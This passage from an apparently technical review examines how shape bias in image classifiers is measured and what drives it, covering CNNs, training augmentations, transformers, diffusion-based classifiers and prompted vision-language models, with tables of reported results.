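The benchmarks differ most on adversarial training. Kim and colleagues call the old result counterintuitive because this training is meant to protect networks against tiny alterations, not to teach them shape, but a training method can have unintended effects. In one series of seven networks, the old score rose from 27% to 74%, increasing at every step as the permitted alterations grew. Noise is unlikely to produce such a steady rise, and guessing could not have taken the score above 50%. Over the same series, shape sensitivity on the new images fell from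 0.66 to 0.43 and texture sensitivity fell from 0.55 to 0.50.

These results can all be true, because strong adversarial training may make a network worse at recognising objects from shape or texture alone but more likely to follow shape when the two conflict. The expectation that such training should make no difference was an assumption, so agreeing with it does not make a benchmark more accurate.

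The p-values may also be too low, because each test compares a group with one baseline network and treats that network's score as exact. Ritter and colleagues found that copies of one network with different random starting values varied noticeably in their preference for shape over colour. If the baseline's score varies similarly, using several copies of it would give a fairer comparison.

### Networks with rounded numbers

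Kim and colleagues also tested quantised ResNets. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with less precision to save memory and computing time, and the networks tested used from 32 bits per number down to 2. Heavier rounding lowered accuracy on ImageNet but raised shape bias on the 2019 images, which would suggest that the less accurate networks saw more like people. On the new images, sensitivity to shape, sensitivity to texture and shape preference all fell.

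The sensitivities are more informative here because they show that the network is getting worse at everything. The rise in the old score may be due to guessing. A failing network guesses more often, which pulls the score towards 50%, so a ResNet that starts at 22% will appear to move towards shape.

Guessing also pulls the new preference score towards 50%, because random rankings give both cues the same low sensitivity. The unrounded ResNets score 50% to 55% on the new images, so guessing would lower some of their scores. The opposite trends on the two benchmarks may therefore have the same cause. Shape match and texture match would help to check this for the old images, since both should approach 6% if the network is mostly guessing.

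### New images or new score

In these comparisons, Kim and colleagues changed both the images and the score, so it is not obvious which change made the difference. Their experiment with less distinctive categories helps, because it kept the rank-based preference score and most of the expected pattern still disappeared. Like the networks trained on conflicting cues, the other three groups that should favour shape no longer differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.068 to 0.707), while adversarial training now did make a difference (p = 0.006).

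The agreement with expectations therefore comes mainly from the images, especially the choice of categories. Presenting the cues separately also makes it possible to measure how well a network recognises each one. Plain accuracy would be enough for this, but ranking gives partial credit for near misses and uses all of ImageNet's labels.

The rank-based score might be more useful on the old conflict images, where shape and texture indicate different classes. If a model ranks "elephant" first for the cat with elephant skin, the original score is the same whether the highest-ranked cat class comes second or four-hundredth. Ranks would show how close the model came to choosing the class indicated by the other cue.

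### When the simple ratio is enough

Because the shape-bias score leaves out answers that match neither cue, it can be used to compare groups that find the images unequally hard, provided the difficulty affects both cues about equally. For example, if a fifth of the images are too garbled for anyone to recognise, shape match and texture match both fall by a fifth, but the score stays the same. Style transfer often affects one cue more than the other, so the match figures need to accompany the score.

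The ratio works best for comparing scores that are far apart. Even if all 479 of ResNet-50's discarded answers had been shape answers, its score would have been 52%, far below the 95.9% for people. But AlexNet and ResNet-50 differ by 9 points in Hermann and colleagues' table, so counting the discarded answers could easily reverse their order.

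## Why ImageNet training produces texture answers

Standard CNNs classify cue-conflict images by texture far more often than by shape. The cause could be their design, because a convolutional filter usually covers only a small region and may pick up local patterns more easily than outlines. It could also be their training, if texture is more useful than shape for classifying ImageNet's photographs. Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by varying the training data and the network design one at a time.

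### Photographs with the textures of paintings

BagNets had reached fairly high accuracy on ImageNet using only small image patches, so a network trained on it may never need to learn global shapes. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which texture does not predict the label. It contains every ImageNet image, redrawn once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The labels stay the same, so two lemurs can have completely different textures.

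The AdaIN technique runs the photograph and the painting through a trained CNN. For each filter, it then shifts and rescales the responses to the photograph until their mean and standard deviation match those for the painting:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Here *x* stands for one filter's responses to the photograph, *y* for its responses to the painting, μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation. A second network turns the adjusted responses back into an image. This takes a single pass, so it was fast enough to apply to all of ImageNet, unlike the step-by-step method used to make the conflict images.

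After training on these images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The result shows that a network with this design can classify by shape, but the design might still contribute to the bias by making texture easier to learn when both cues predict the label, as they do in ordinary photographs.

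They also used BagNets to check whether small patches still sufficed. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image:

| Network | Largest patch it can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no fixed limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

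On the stylised images, the network limited to the smallest patches lost 60 percentage points of accuracy, while the full network lost only 14. The network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels still scored far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so patches of that size contain a lot of useful information, probably including local shapes. The stylised images force a network to use larger features, but those features need not be whole outlines.

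Geirhos and colleagues started the stylised training from networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results. The texture bias those networks had learned is therefore reversible. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, which they take as a sign that its shape-based features generalise well. But some of that accuracy may be left over from the earlier training.

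### Practice for the test

A network trained on stylised images might score well simply because the test images are stylised too. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) raise this objection in *The Shape of Events*, though they are not quite right that the same style-transfer procedure produced both sets. The test images came from a slower method and took their textures from objects instead of paintings. But both methods adjust the statistics of a CNN's filter responses and spread the new texture over the background. After training on more than a million such images, a network may have learned to disregard whatever style transfer adds, which would raise its shape bias even if it had become no better at recognising shapes.

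Tests without style transfer suggest that what the networks learned from Stylized-ImageNet also applies to other kinds of images. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet gave more shape answers than the ordinary one on silhouettes filled with texture, though it did worse on plain black silhouettes. When Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together, its shape bias rose from 21% to 43%, and its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes rose from 23.7% to 30.8%.

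Doshi and colleagues found that the parts of an image that influenced the stylised ResNet-50's answers were often still small fragments rich in texture. The training may have taught the network to ignore misleading textures without teaching it to use the whole object. An experiment that changed the bias without any stylised images in training would be more useful for finding out what causes texture answers.

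### Learning shape and texture separately

Hermann and colleagues first tested whether CNNs learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images, labeled by shape in one version and by texture in the other. They varied the amount of training data from 5% to 100% and tracked how quickly accuracy rose. They used the 2019 images, Navon figures (large letters made of small ones), and photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as fog and motion blur, where the distortion counted as the texture.

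Overall, the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. Results from the 2019 images may overstate how easily they learned shape. Hermann and colleagues held out some of the source photographs and textures for testing. Judging by the sizes they report (716 images for training and about 483 for testing), they appear to have tested on every image with at least one unfamiliar source. If so, about three quarters of the test images showed an object photograph that the network had already seen with a different texture, but only about a sixth had a familiar texture. This would have made the shape task easier for reasons unrelated to shape.

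The Navon figures allow a fairer comparison, because a perfect classifier would do equally well on both tasks. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. A BagNet limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels learned the small letters more easily, so recognising the large ones seems to require information from a wider area.

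CNNs therefore have no general difficulty learning shape. But only one cue predicted the label in these experiments, whereas both do in ImageNet, and a network that can learn either cue may still favour one. Navon figures are also much simpler than photographs. The experiments make CNN design a less likely explanation for texture bias, but they do not rule it out.

### Why cropping matters

Standard ImageNet training rarely uses whole photographs. Each time the training program uses a photograph, it cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. This technique, called random cropping, improves accuracy because the network trains on many variants of each photograph.

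A square crop covering 8% of a square photograph has sides 28% as long as the photograph's. If the photograph shows a tabby cat, the crop may contain only fur, but it is still labeled "tabby cat". Larger crops may cut off the head or legs, and resizing a rectangular crop to a square changes the cat's proportions. Most crops will show fur and few will show the complete outline, so fur predicts the label more reliably.

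Hermann and colleagues tested this by training the same networks on crops from the centre of each photograph:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
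| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Shape bias rose in all four networks, though accuracy fell. More guessing is unlikely to explain the rise in ResNet-50, even though guessing pushes shape bias towards 50%. The network's shape match rose from 11.7% to 16.3%, whereas more guessing would have pulled it down towards 6%. In a further experiment, Hermann and colleagues kept the crops random but raised their minimum size in steps from 8% to 64% of the photograph, and shape bias rose with the minimum size.

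The effect of cropping may be partly specific to this test, because each conflict image shows a complete object and so resembles a centre crop more than a random crop. All four networks still gave mostly texture answers, so cropping is only part of the explanation.

### Distorted colours, blur and noise

ImageNet's photographs are mostly well lit, whereas people see objects in all kinds of light. Hermann and colleagues suspected that more varied images would make networks rely more on shape. They altered a random half of the training images and added the changes one at a time, so that each row of the table includes all the changes above it:

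| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
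| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The final network gave mostly shape answers, and practice with style transfer cannot explain this because its training involved none. Shape match more than tripled, while the network answered with one of the two cues about as often as before (61.6% of images, compared with 60.1%), so the answers moved from texture to shape.

Blur and noise hide fine detail such as individual hairs but leave most outlines visible. Colour distortion makes colour a less reliable guide to the label. It probably also weakens the texture cue in the cue-conflict test, since style transfer copies the colours of the texture image. Two other changes had little effect when used alone. Quarter turns left shape bias at 19.4%, and blanking out part of the image raised it only to 21.4%.

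Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.5 points in all, mostly after the switch to larger crops. This trade-off suggests why standard training leads to texture answers. Engineers choose training methods, such as aggressive cropping, that give high accuracy on ImageNet, and a network that relies on textures such as fur loses little accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### The labels and the training task

ImageNet's class list could favour texture, because telling similar dog breeds apart requires attention to their coats. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks without class labels, then freezing the convolutional layers and training only the last part to name the ImageNet classes.

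One of these networks was trained to tell how far an image had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, mainly because its texture match was lower (29.8% compared with 48.2%). Its shape match was nearly the same (14.2% compared with 13.5%). The lower texture match may be because patterns that look the same at any angle are useless for judging rotation.

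SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns from altered photographs without labels, reached a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained with labels on the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to matter more than the absence of labels. Exemplar, another label-free method, lowered shape bias to 14.4%, which makes class labels unlikely to be the main cause of texture answers.

The answers a network learns to give can still make a difference, as Kihara and colleagues found with event cameras. These cameras record only changes in brightness, so edges stand out. A "teacher" network learned to classify event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. A "student" ResNet-34 then trained on the ordinary photographs, learning partly from the correct labels and partly by imitating the percentages the teacher gave each category.

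The student's shape bias was 37.5%, compared with 21.2% for a ResNet-34 that learned from the labels alone. When the student learned only from the teacher, its shape bias reached 48.7%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 53.5%, so guessing may account for some of the increase. Shape bias also rose in four other CNN designs. The photographs were the same throughout, so they alone do not determine the preference.

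### Shape information inside the network

A network may give a texture answer because it has no information about the shape, or because it has that information but gives it little weight. To find out which, Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet with centre crops, recorded their activity on the conflict images, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shape or the texture from that activity.

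From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. From ResNet-50, just before the final averaging over positions, it identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The same ResNet-50 named the shape in only 15.7% of images when it gave its own answers.

In AlexNet, accuracy for shape fell through the fully connected layers, which turn the features into class scores, while accuracy for texture rose. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape fell after the averaging step, which removes information about where each feature occurred. So the networks seem to carry shape information almost to the end and then lose much of it or leave it unused.

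The figures for shape may be too high, because the classifiers used the same split of the images as the earlier learning experiment and had probably been trained on most of the test photographs with other textures. A classifier trained to identify shape can also use patterns in the network's activity that do not affect the network's own answer. Even so, the gap between 66% and 16% is too large to dismiss easily.

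### Counting shape and texture dimensions

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a layer represents shape and how much represents texture. They defined shape as the silhouette alone. They used AdaIN to redraw photographs of single objects, each in five different textures. This gave them pairs made from the same photograph, with the same shape but different textures, and pairs showing different objects with only the texture in common.

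For each unit *i* in a layer, they calculated the correlation between its responses to the first and second images of many such pairs:

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_p (u_{ip}-\bar{u}_i)(v_{ip}-\bar{v}_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (u_{ip}-\bar{u}_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_p (v_{ip}-\bar{v}_i)^2}}$$

Here $u_{ip}$ and $v_{ip}$ are the unit's responses to the first and second image of pair *p*, and a bar marks the average over all pairs. If a unit represents shape, its responses to the two images should be correlated across pairs that share a shape. Islam and colleagues combined the correlations of all units into one score for shape and one for texture, and included a fixed baseline for everything else. They then used a softmax, which also turns a classifier's scores into percentages, to divide the layer's dimensions among the three.

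The results for the last stage, which has 2,048 dimensions, were:

| Network and training | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50, both sets, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 |

The differences between networks in these numbers are more informative than the numbers themselves, which are not counts of actual shape and texture units. A softmax gives every factor a share above zero, and even BagNet-9, which cannot use more than 9 by 9 pixels at a time, gets 276 dimensions for silhouettes. Training on stylised images moved about 200 dimensions from texture to shape, and nearly all of the change occurred in the last two of the network's five stages.

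After a final period of training on ordinary ImageNet, the network in the third row gave shape and texture answers in nearly the same proportions as a standard network. Training on ordinary photographs therefore seems to make a network favour texture even after it has learned to rely more on shape.

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) applied the same method to a much larger collection of networks. Shape took up roughly 18–27% of the dimensions and texture 21–32%, with a strong negative correlation between them (r = −0.91). The remaining dimensions made up about 50–55% of the total in all the networks, so a larger share for shape almost automatically left less for texture. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that learning one cue displaces the other.

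Islam and colleagues also tested whether a frozen network retains enough information to trace an object. They trained three more convolutional layers to mark which pixels belonged to the object, and measured the overlap with the correct outline. The overlap was 79.8% with features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 82.2% when they trained the whole network for the task, and 58.0% with random features. Most of this information was present after only ten passes through ImageNet.

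This is strong evidence that a network trained only to classify objects also represents where they are. But the photographs had their normal textures, so the added layers could have found an object's edge from a change in texture, such as fur to grass. On stylised photographs the overlap fell to 45.7%, compared with 60.3% for a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The ordinary network can locate an object's outline, but it seems to need familiar textures to do so reliably.

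### Changing the design

Some design differences have little effect on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues tested three CORnet networks, which imitate the structure of the primate visual system, and found scores of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. They also tested a ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with attention, a mechanism that weights positions by their content. It scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way. But each position could attend only to a nearby 7 by 7 neighbourhood, so this network too built its answer from local regions.

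Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, widened the area that a trained CNN draws on. A max-pooling layer keeps only the strongest response in each small window. Dilation spaces the window's positions further apart, so the same number covers a larger area. Sawada and colleagues doubled the spacing in a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and retrained only its last layer on six small image datasets.

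Sawada and colleagues expected dilation to help where shape matters most. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on silhouettes and 1.7 on traffic signs, but fell by 0.9 on sketches, 1.6 on cartoon faces, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds. They interpret this pattern as a shift towards shape. However, the fall on sketches is evidence against that interpretation, and the other losses may have occurred simply because the frozen filters no longer received the kind of input they had learned to process. The researchers did not use conflict images, so their results do not establish that dilation changes whether a network follows shape or texture when the two conflict. They also did not test their statement that texture bias is inherent to convolutional networks.

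Changing a trained network's activations can also increase its shape bias, without any retraining. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) took an AlexNet and a VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet. For each filter, they kept only the strongest responses across the image and set the rest to zero. Shape bias rose considerably, and with 10% or 20% of responses kept, it was as high as in leading vision transformers of the time.

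Li and colleagues argue that strong responses carry most of the structure of an image and weak ones most of its texture. When they generated textures from the weak responses alone, much of the structure disappeared. Since the filters had not changed, the result also supports the finding that a texture-biased network contains usable shape information. The network may not have become better at recognising shapes, because removing weak responses could raise the ratio just by reducing texture answers.

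The best evidence that design matters comes from CNNs with very large filters. Most modern CNNs use filters 3 positions wide, while the network in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) has filters up to 31 wide. This network had a much higher shape bias than a version with small filters, which scored about the same as ResNet-152. The paper attributes the difference to the larger area of the image that influences each unit. A successor, *UniRepLKNet* (2023), made 20% more decisions by shape than the 2022 network after both trained on the same enlarged version of ImageNet.

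Training on ImageNet does not produce the same preference in every CNN. Kayyam attributes this to architecture, but that is hard to reconcile with Hermann and colleagues' results, in which one architecture scored from 19.5% to 62.2% depending on its training. Architecture and training probably both contribute. Random crops make outlines an unreliable guide to the label, and small filters make it harder to assemble outlines from distant parts of the image. Training small-filter and large-filter networks on random crops and, separately, on centre crops would show whether large filters still help when the whole object is in view.

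## Results for transformers, generative models and vision-language models

Most of the networks discussed so far are CNNs trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Later models differ in design, amount of training data and training task, and many score far higher on the cue-conflict images. Their scores are harder to compare because some of these models have no fixed list of classes, so experimenters need another way to get an answer from them.

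### Transformers and larger training sets

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including the cue-conflict set, for which they reused the human answers from the 2019 experiment. Twenty-four of the models were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet. The others included five vision transformers and CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images.

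No model reached the human shape bias, but several kinds had a higher shape bias than standard CNNs. The vision transformers scored above most of those CNNs. Across five ResNet-50s, shape bias rose steadily with the amount of adversarial training, and the one with the most scored above nearly all the other models.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 22.3% for ResNet-50, 28.6% for ResNet-152 and 45.4% for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. The transformer had also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so its design may account for only part of its higher shape bias.

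ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, reached a shape bias of 87%, which *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes as the highest recorded in a vision model at the time. The model was trained first on about 4 billion images, then on ImageNet.

ViT-22B's strong preference for shape is surprising because its training ended with a period on ImageNet. Islam and colleagues found that a last round of ordinary ImageNet training returned a network to its usual texture bias, and Gavrikov and colleagues report that a CLIP transformer's shape bias fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after such training. ImageNet training evidently does not erase a shape preference in every network, but it is unclear whether ViT-22B kept its preference because of its size, its earlier training or the details of the last stage.

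### Using an image generator as a classifier

Text-to-image generators were the first models to match the human score. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

A generator does not normally name objects, but it can indicate how well a description fits an existing picture. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images with the help of a caption. To classify a dog with clock texture, the experimenters added noise to the picture and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, with captions such as "A bad photo of a dog" and "A bad photo of a clock". They repeated this with different amounts of noise and chose the category whose reconstructions came closest to the original:

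$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde{x}(x_t,y,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *x* is the original picture, $x_t$ is the picture with noise level *t*, and $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction for category *y*. The average is over noise levels and random noise patterns ε. The weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ makes lightly noised pictures count most. For Stable Diffusion, the comparison uses a compressed representation of the picture instead of its pixels.

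Bayes' rule justifies this method. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable category is the one that makes the picture most probable. The reconstruction error approximates how improbable the picture is under each caption. Parti needs no noise because it converts a picture into a sequence of symbols and calculates that sequence's probability directly.

This procedure could favour shape partly because the experimenters shrank the images for Imagen from 224 pixels wide to 64 by 64, which removes fine detail. Low resolution cannot explain the whole effect, since Stable Diffusion received images enlarged to 512 pixels and still had a shape bias of 93%, but it may have helped Imagen reach 99%. Testing the other models and people on the shrunken images would be a simple check.

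Second, the procedure adds noise, which had already raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' training experiments. Jaini and colleagues suspected that training with noise makes diffusion models favour shape, so they added similar noise to the training images of a ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean test images, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images as well. They emphasise the 78%, but only the 57% is comparable with the 2019 scores, which came from people and networks tested on clean images. The noise-trained network also had 300 passes through ImageNet instead of the standard 90, and longer training can itself raise shape bias.

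Parti reached 92% without noise, so a human-level score does not require noise. The three generators also differ from ordinary classifiers in training data, size and use of language, and Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the result to one factor.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) made a more controlled comparison. It used joint energy-based models, which learn both to classify images and to judge how plausible an image is, and varied the weight given to the second task. Shape bias rose steadily with this weight, to nearly 70% in the best mixed models. The gradual rise is good evidence that generative training itself increases shape bias. Adjusting the test image step by step according to the model's estimate of plausibility raised shape bias further, but had almost no effect on a network trained only to classify.

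### Human-level scores and human errors

Two observers can have the same shape bias and still have trouble with different images. To compare their mistakes, researchers use error consistency, which measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what chance would produce. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and they agree in this sense on a fraction $c_{obs}$ of the images, then

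$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose both observers are right on 95% of the images. If they never err on the same image, they still agree on 90% of the images. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so κ is slightly below zero. If all their mistakes fall on the same images, κ is 1.

Gavrikov and colleagues count any answer other than the shape category as a mistake on conflict images. Under this rule, a network with a strong texture bias can reach only low agreement (κ) with people, whichever images it gets wrong. If a person names the shape in 80% of the images and a network does so in 12%, κ cannot exceed about 0.07. If the network names the shape in 70%, the limit rises to 0.74, although the actual κ may be lower.

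Jaini and colleagues found that, on the conflict images, the ordinary classifiers made mistakes similar to one another's, while the generators' mistakes were closer to people's. Some of this difference may follow from the limit just described, since the generators gave far more shape answers.

Over all 17 image sets, the relation between shape bias and human-like errors is much weaker. The table gives both measures for some of the models that Jaini and colleagues compared:

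| Model | Shape bias | Error consistency with people, all 17 sets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.18 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per category | 57% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one caption per category | 80% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, 384-pixel images | 87% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.26 |
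| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 |

Imagen has the highest value in both columns, but its error consistency is still well below the agreement among people. Parti's shape bias is within the human range, yet its errors resemble people's less than those of CLIP, which has a shape bias of 57%. Adding noise in training and testing nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias but slightly lowered its error consistency. A near-human shape bias thus means that a model chooses shape over texture about as often as people do, but it is weak evidence that the model recognises objects in the same way.

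Among the ViT-22B versions, the one for 384-pixel images came closest to human accuracy on the 17 sets, and the one for 560-pixel images had the most human-like pattern of errors.

Training data seems to influence errors more than design does. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that standard CNNs, transformers and networks trained without labels mostly misclassified the same sketches. They also found evidence that two different CNNs trained on the same photographs make more similar errors than two copies of one CNN, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet. They proposed that this happens because networks trained on similar data learn to exploit the same regularities. But more data is not always enough to make a network's errors resemble people's. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was highly accurate on the altered images, but its errors were much less like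 people's than CLIP's were.

Some differences between models may still depend on architecture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) reports that three transformers were better than a CNN at predicting how well people recognise textures.

### Why CLIP has several scores

CLIP compares an image with written captions. To classify a conflict image, an experimenter writes a caption for each of the 16 categories and chooses the one whose representation is most similar to the image's, so the wording of the captions can affect the result.

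It is unclear how much the wording of the captions matters. Jaini and colleagues report a shape bias of 80% with one caption per category and 57% with an average over 80 captions. But when Gavrikov and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-L/14 with the same 80 captions, with "a photo of a" and with only the category name, all three scores were between 60% and 61%. The single caption in the earlier study was probably "A bad photo of a", which might explain the difference. The two studies may also have used different networks, because the earlier one describes the large version of CLIP in its text but lists a smaller one in its results tables.

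Training on captions does not guarantee a shape preference. The CLIP version built on a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of about 21%, no higher than that of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a different way of using language, which produced a marked shift towards shape on a new set of conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The effect of language may therefore depend on how it is used in training and on the network's design.

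Kim and colleagues instead froze three OpenCLIP transformers (public counterparts of CLIP, trained on 2 billion captioned images) and trained a linear classifier on each to name ImageNet's classes. On the original conflict images, two of the three showed no clear shape preference, with scores not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.276 and p = 0.565). On the separate shape and texture images of REFINED-BIAS, all three clearly favoured shape (p = 0.002 or less).

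Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure of the original images, because they argue that training with captions should encourage the use of shape. Another possibility is that the added classifier, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, gave more weight to texture. In that case both results can be right, since REFINED-BIAS does not set the cues in conflict. Testing the same three networks with captions instead of the added classifier would help to decide between these explanations.

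Kim and colleagues tested three versions of DINOv2 in the same way and found a significant shape preference in all three with the original images. DINOv2 is a family of transformers trained on 142 million images without labels or captions, so a shape preference does not require language. The result also means that tests with the original images can probably detect such a preference in large frozen models.

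### Vision-language models

A vision-language model combines an image network, often a version of CLIP, with a language model that reads the image network's output together with a written question. Gavrikov and colleagues tested 23 such models from 2023 and early 2024. They asked, "Which option best describes the image?", labelled the 16 categories with letters and told the model to reply with a letter. Nineteen models followed these instructions well enough to be scored.

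The vision-language models' shape bias ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for one version of InstructBLIP. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1%. These models scored well above ResNet-50 and well below people. They are now several generations old, so their scores are not a reliable guide to current multimodal models.

Gavrikov and colleagues also asked the models to describe each image briefly, and used a separate program to match the description to a category. Among models that could do both tasks, average shape bias was similar for the descriptions (63.9%) and the lettered question (61.6%). But nearly a third of the descriptions mentioned none of the 16 objects, and the program still assigned them a category. For GPT-4V, 60% of the descriptions mentioned none of the objects, and leaving these out raised its shape bias from 53.6% to 62.9%.

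In eleven comparisons between a complete vision-language model and its own image network, the change in shape bias ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points and averaged almost exactly zero. Four of the changes were statistically significant, two in each direction. These results give only limited support to the paper's suggestion that adding a language model makes the answers more shape-based than those of the image network alone. Most of the advantage over ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from the image network, although the language model can move the score either way.

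### Changing the score with a prompt

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a vision-language model can be prompted to classify by shape or by texture. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or "Identify the primary texture in the image". Asking for texture usually shifted the answers more than asking for shape, which often had little effect.

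A language model then searched for more effective prompts. It proposed a prompt, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and proposed another. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% with the neutral question, and the prompts from the search moved it to between 49% and 72%. The search used the test images, so these prompts might have less effect on new images.

The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed across prompts. InternVL-Chat matched one of the cues on about 89% of the 1,200 conflict images, so a 23-point range in shape bias means that its answer switched from one cue to the other on roughly 250 images. For at least these images, the model could identify both the shape and the texture, and the prompt determined which one it named.

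The 68% score therefore describes InternVL-Chat's answers to a particular question, not a fixed property of the model. The score from a neutral question can still be a stable default. Five neutral wordings of the multiple-choice question gave scores between 59.2% and 60.2% for another model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Comparing models, however, requires the same question and the same way of extracting answers.

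The human score also depends on the instruction. Gavrikov and colleagues note that it fell from 96% to about 70% when participants in the 2019 experiment were told to go by texture, a shift similar in size to InternVL-Chat's. Telling people to go by shape could not raise their score much, because it was already 96%. InternVL-Chat's score had much more room to rise, but even the best prompt added only about 4 points.

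Changing the images had a much larger effect. Gavrikov and colleagues raised InternVL-Chat's shape bias to 91.7% by adding random noise, and lowered it to 6.1% by cutting the images into small patches and shuffling them. Part of each shift came from losing the other cue, texture with noise and shape with shuffling. But moderate noise also increased the number of correct shape answers, so the model could recognise some shapes it had not named when the texture was clear.

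## Removing one cue instead of setting two in conflict

Adding noise to a cue-conflict image, or shuffling its patches, changes a model's shape bias by damaging one of the cues. Researchers can also weaken one cue in ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture agree, while leaving the other as intact as possible. They then measure how much accuracy the network loses. This method needs no style transfer, so it avoids the flaws of the 2019 images. However, it measures how much the network relies on the weakened cue rather than which cue it follows when the two conflict.

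### Preference and reliance

The cue-conflict test measures cue preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues disagree. Suppressing a cue measures feature reliance, which is how much the network's accuracy on ordinary images depends on that cue. A network can strongly prefer a cue in the conflict test but lose little accuracy on ordinary images when that cue is suppressed.

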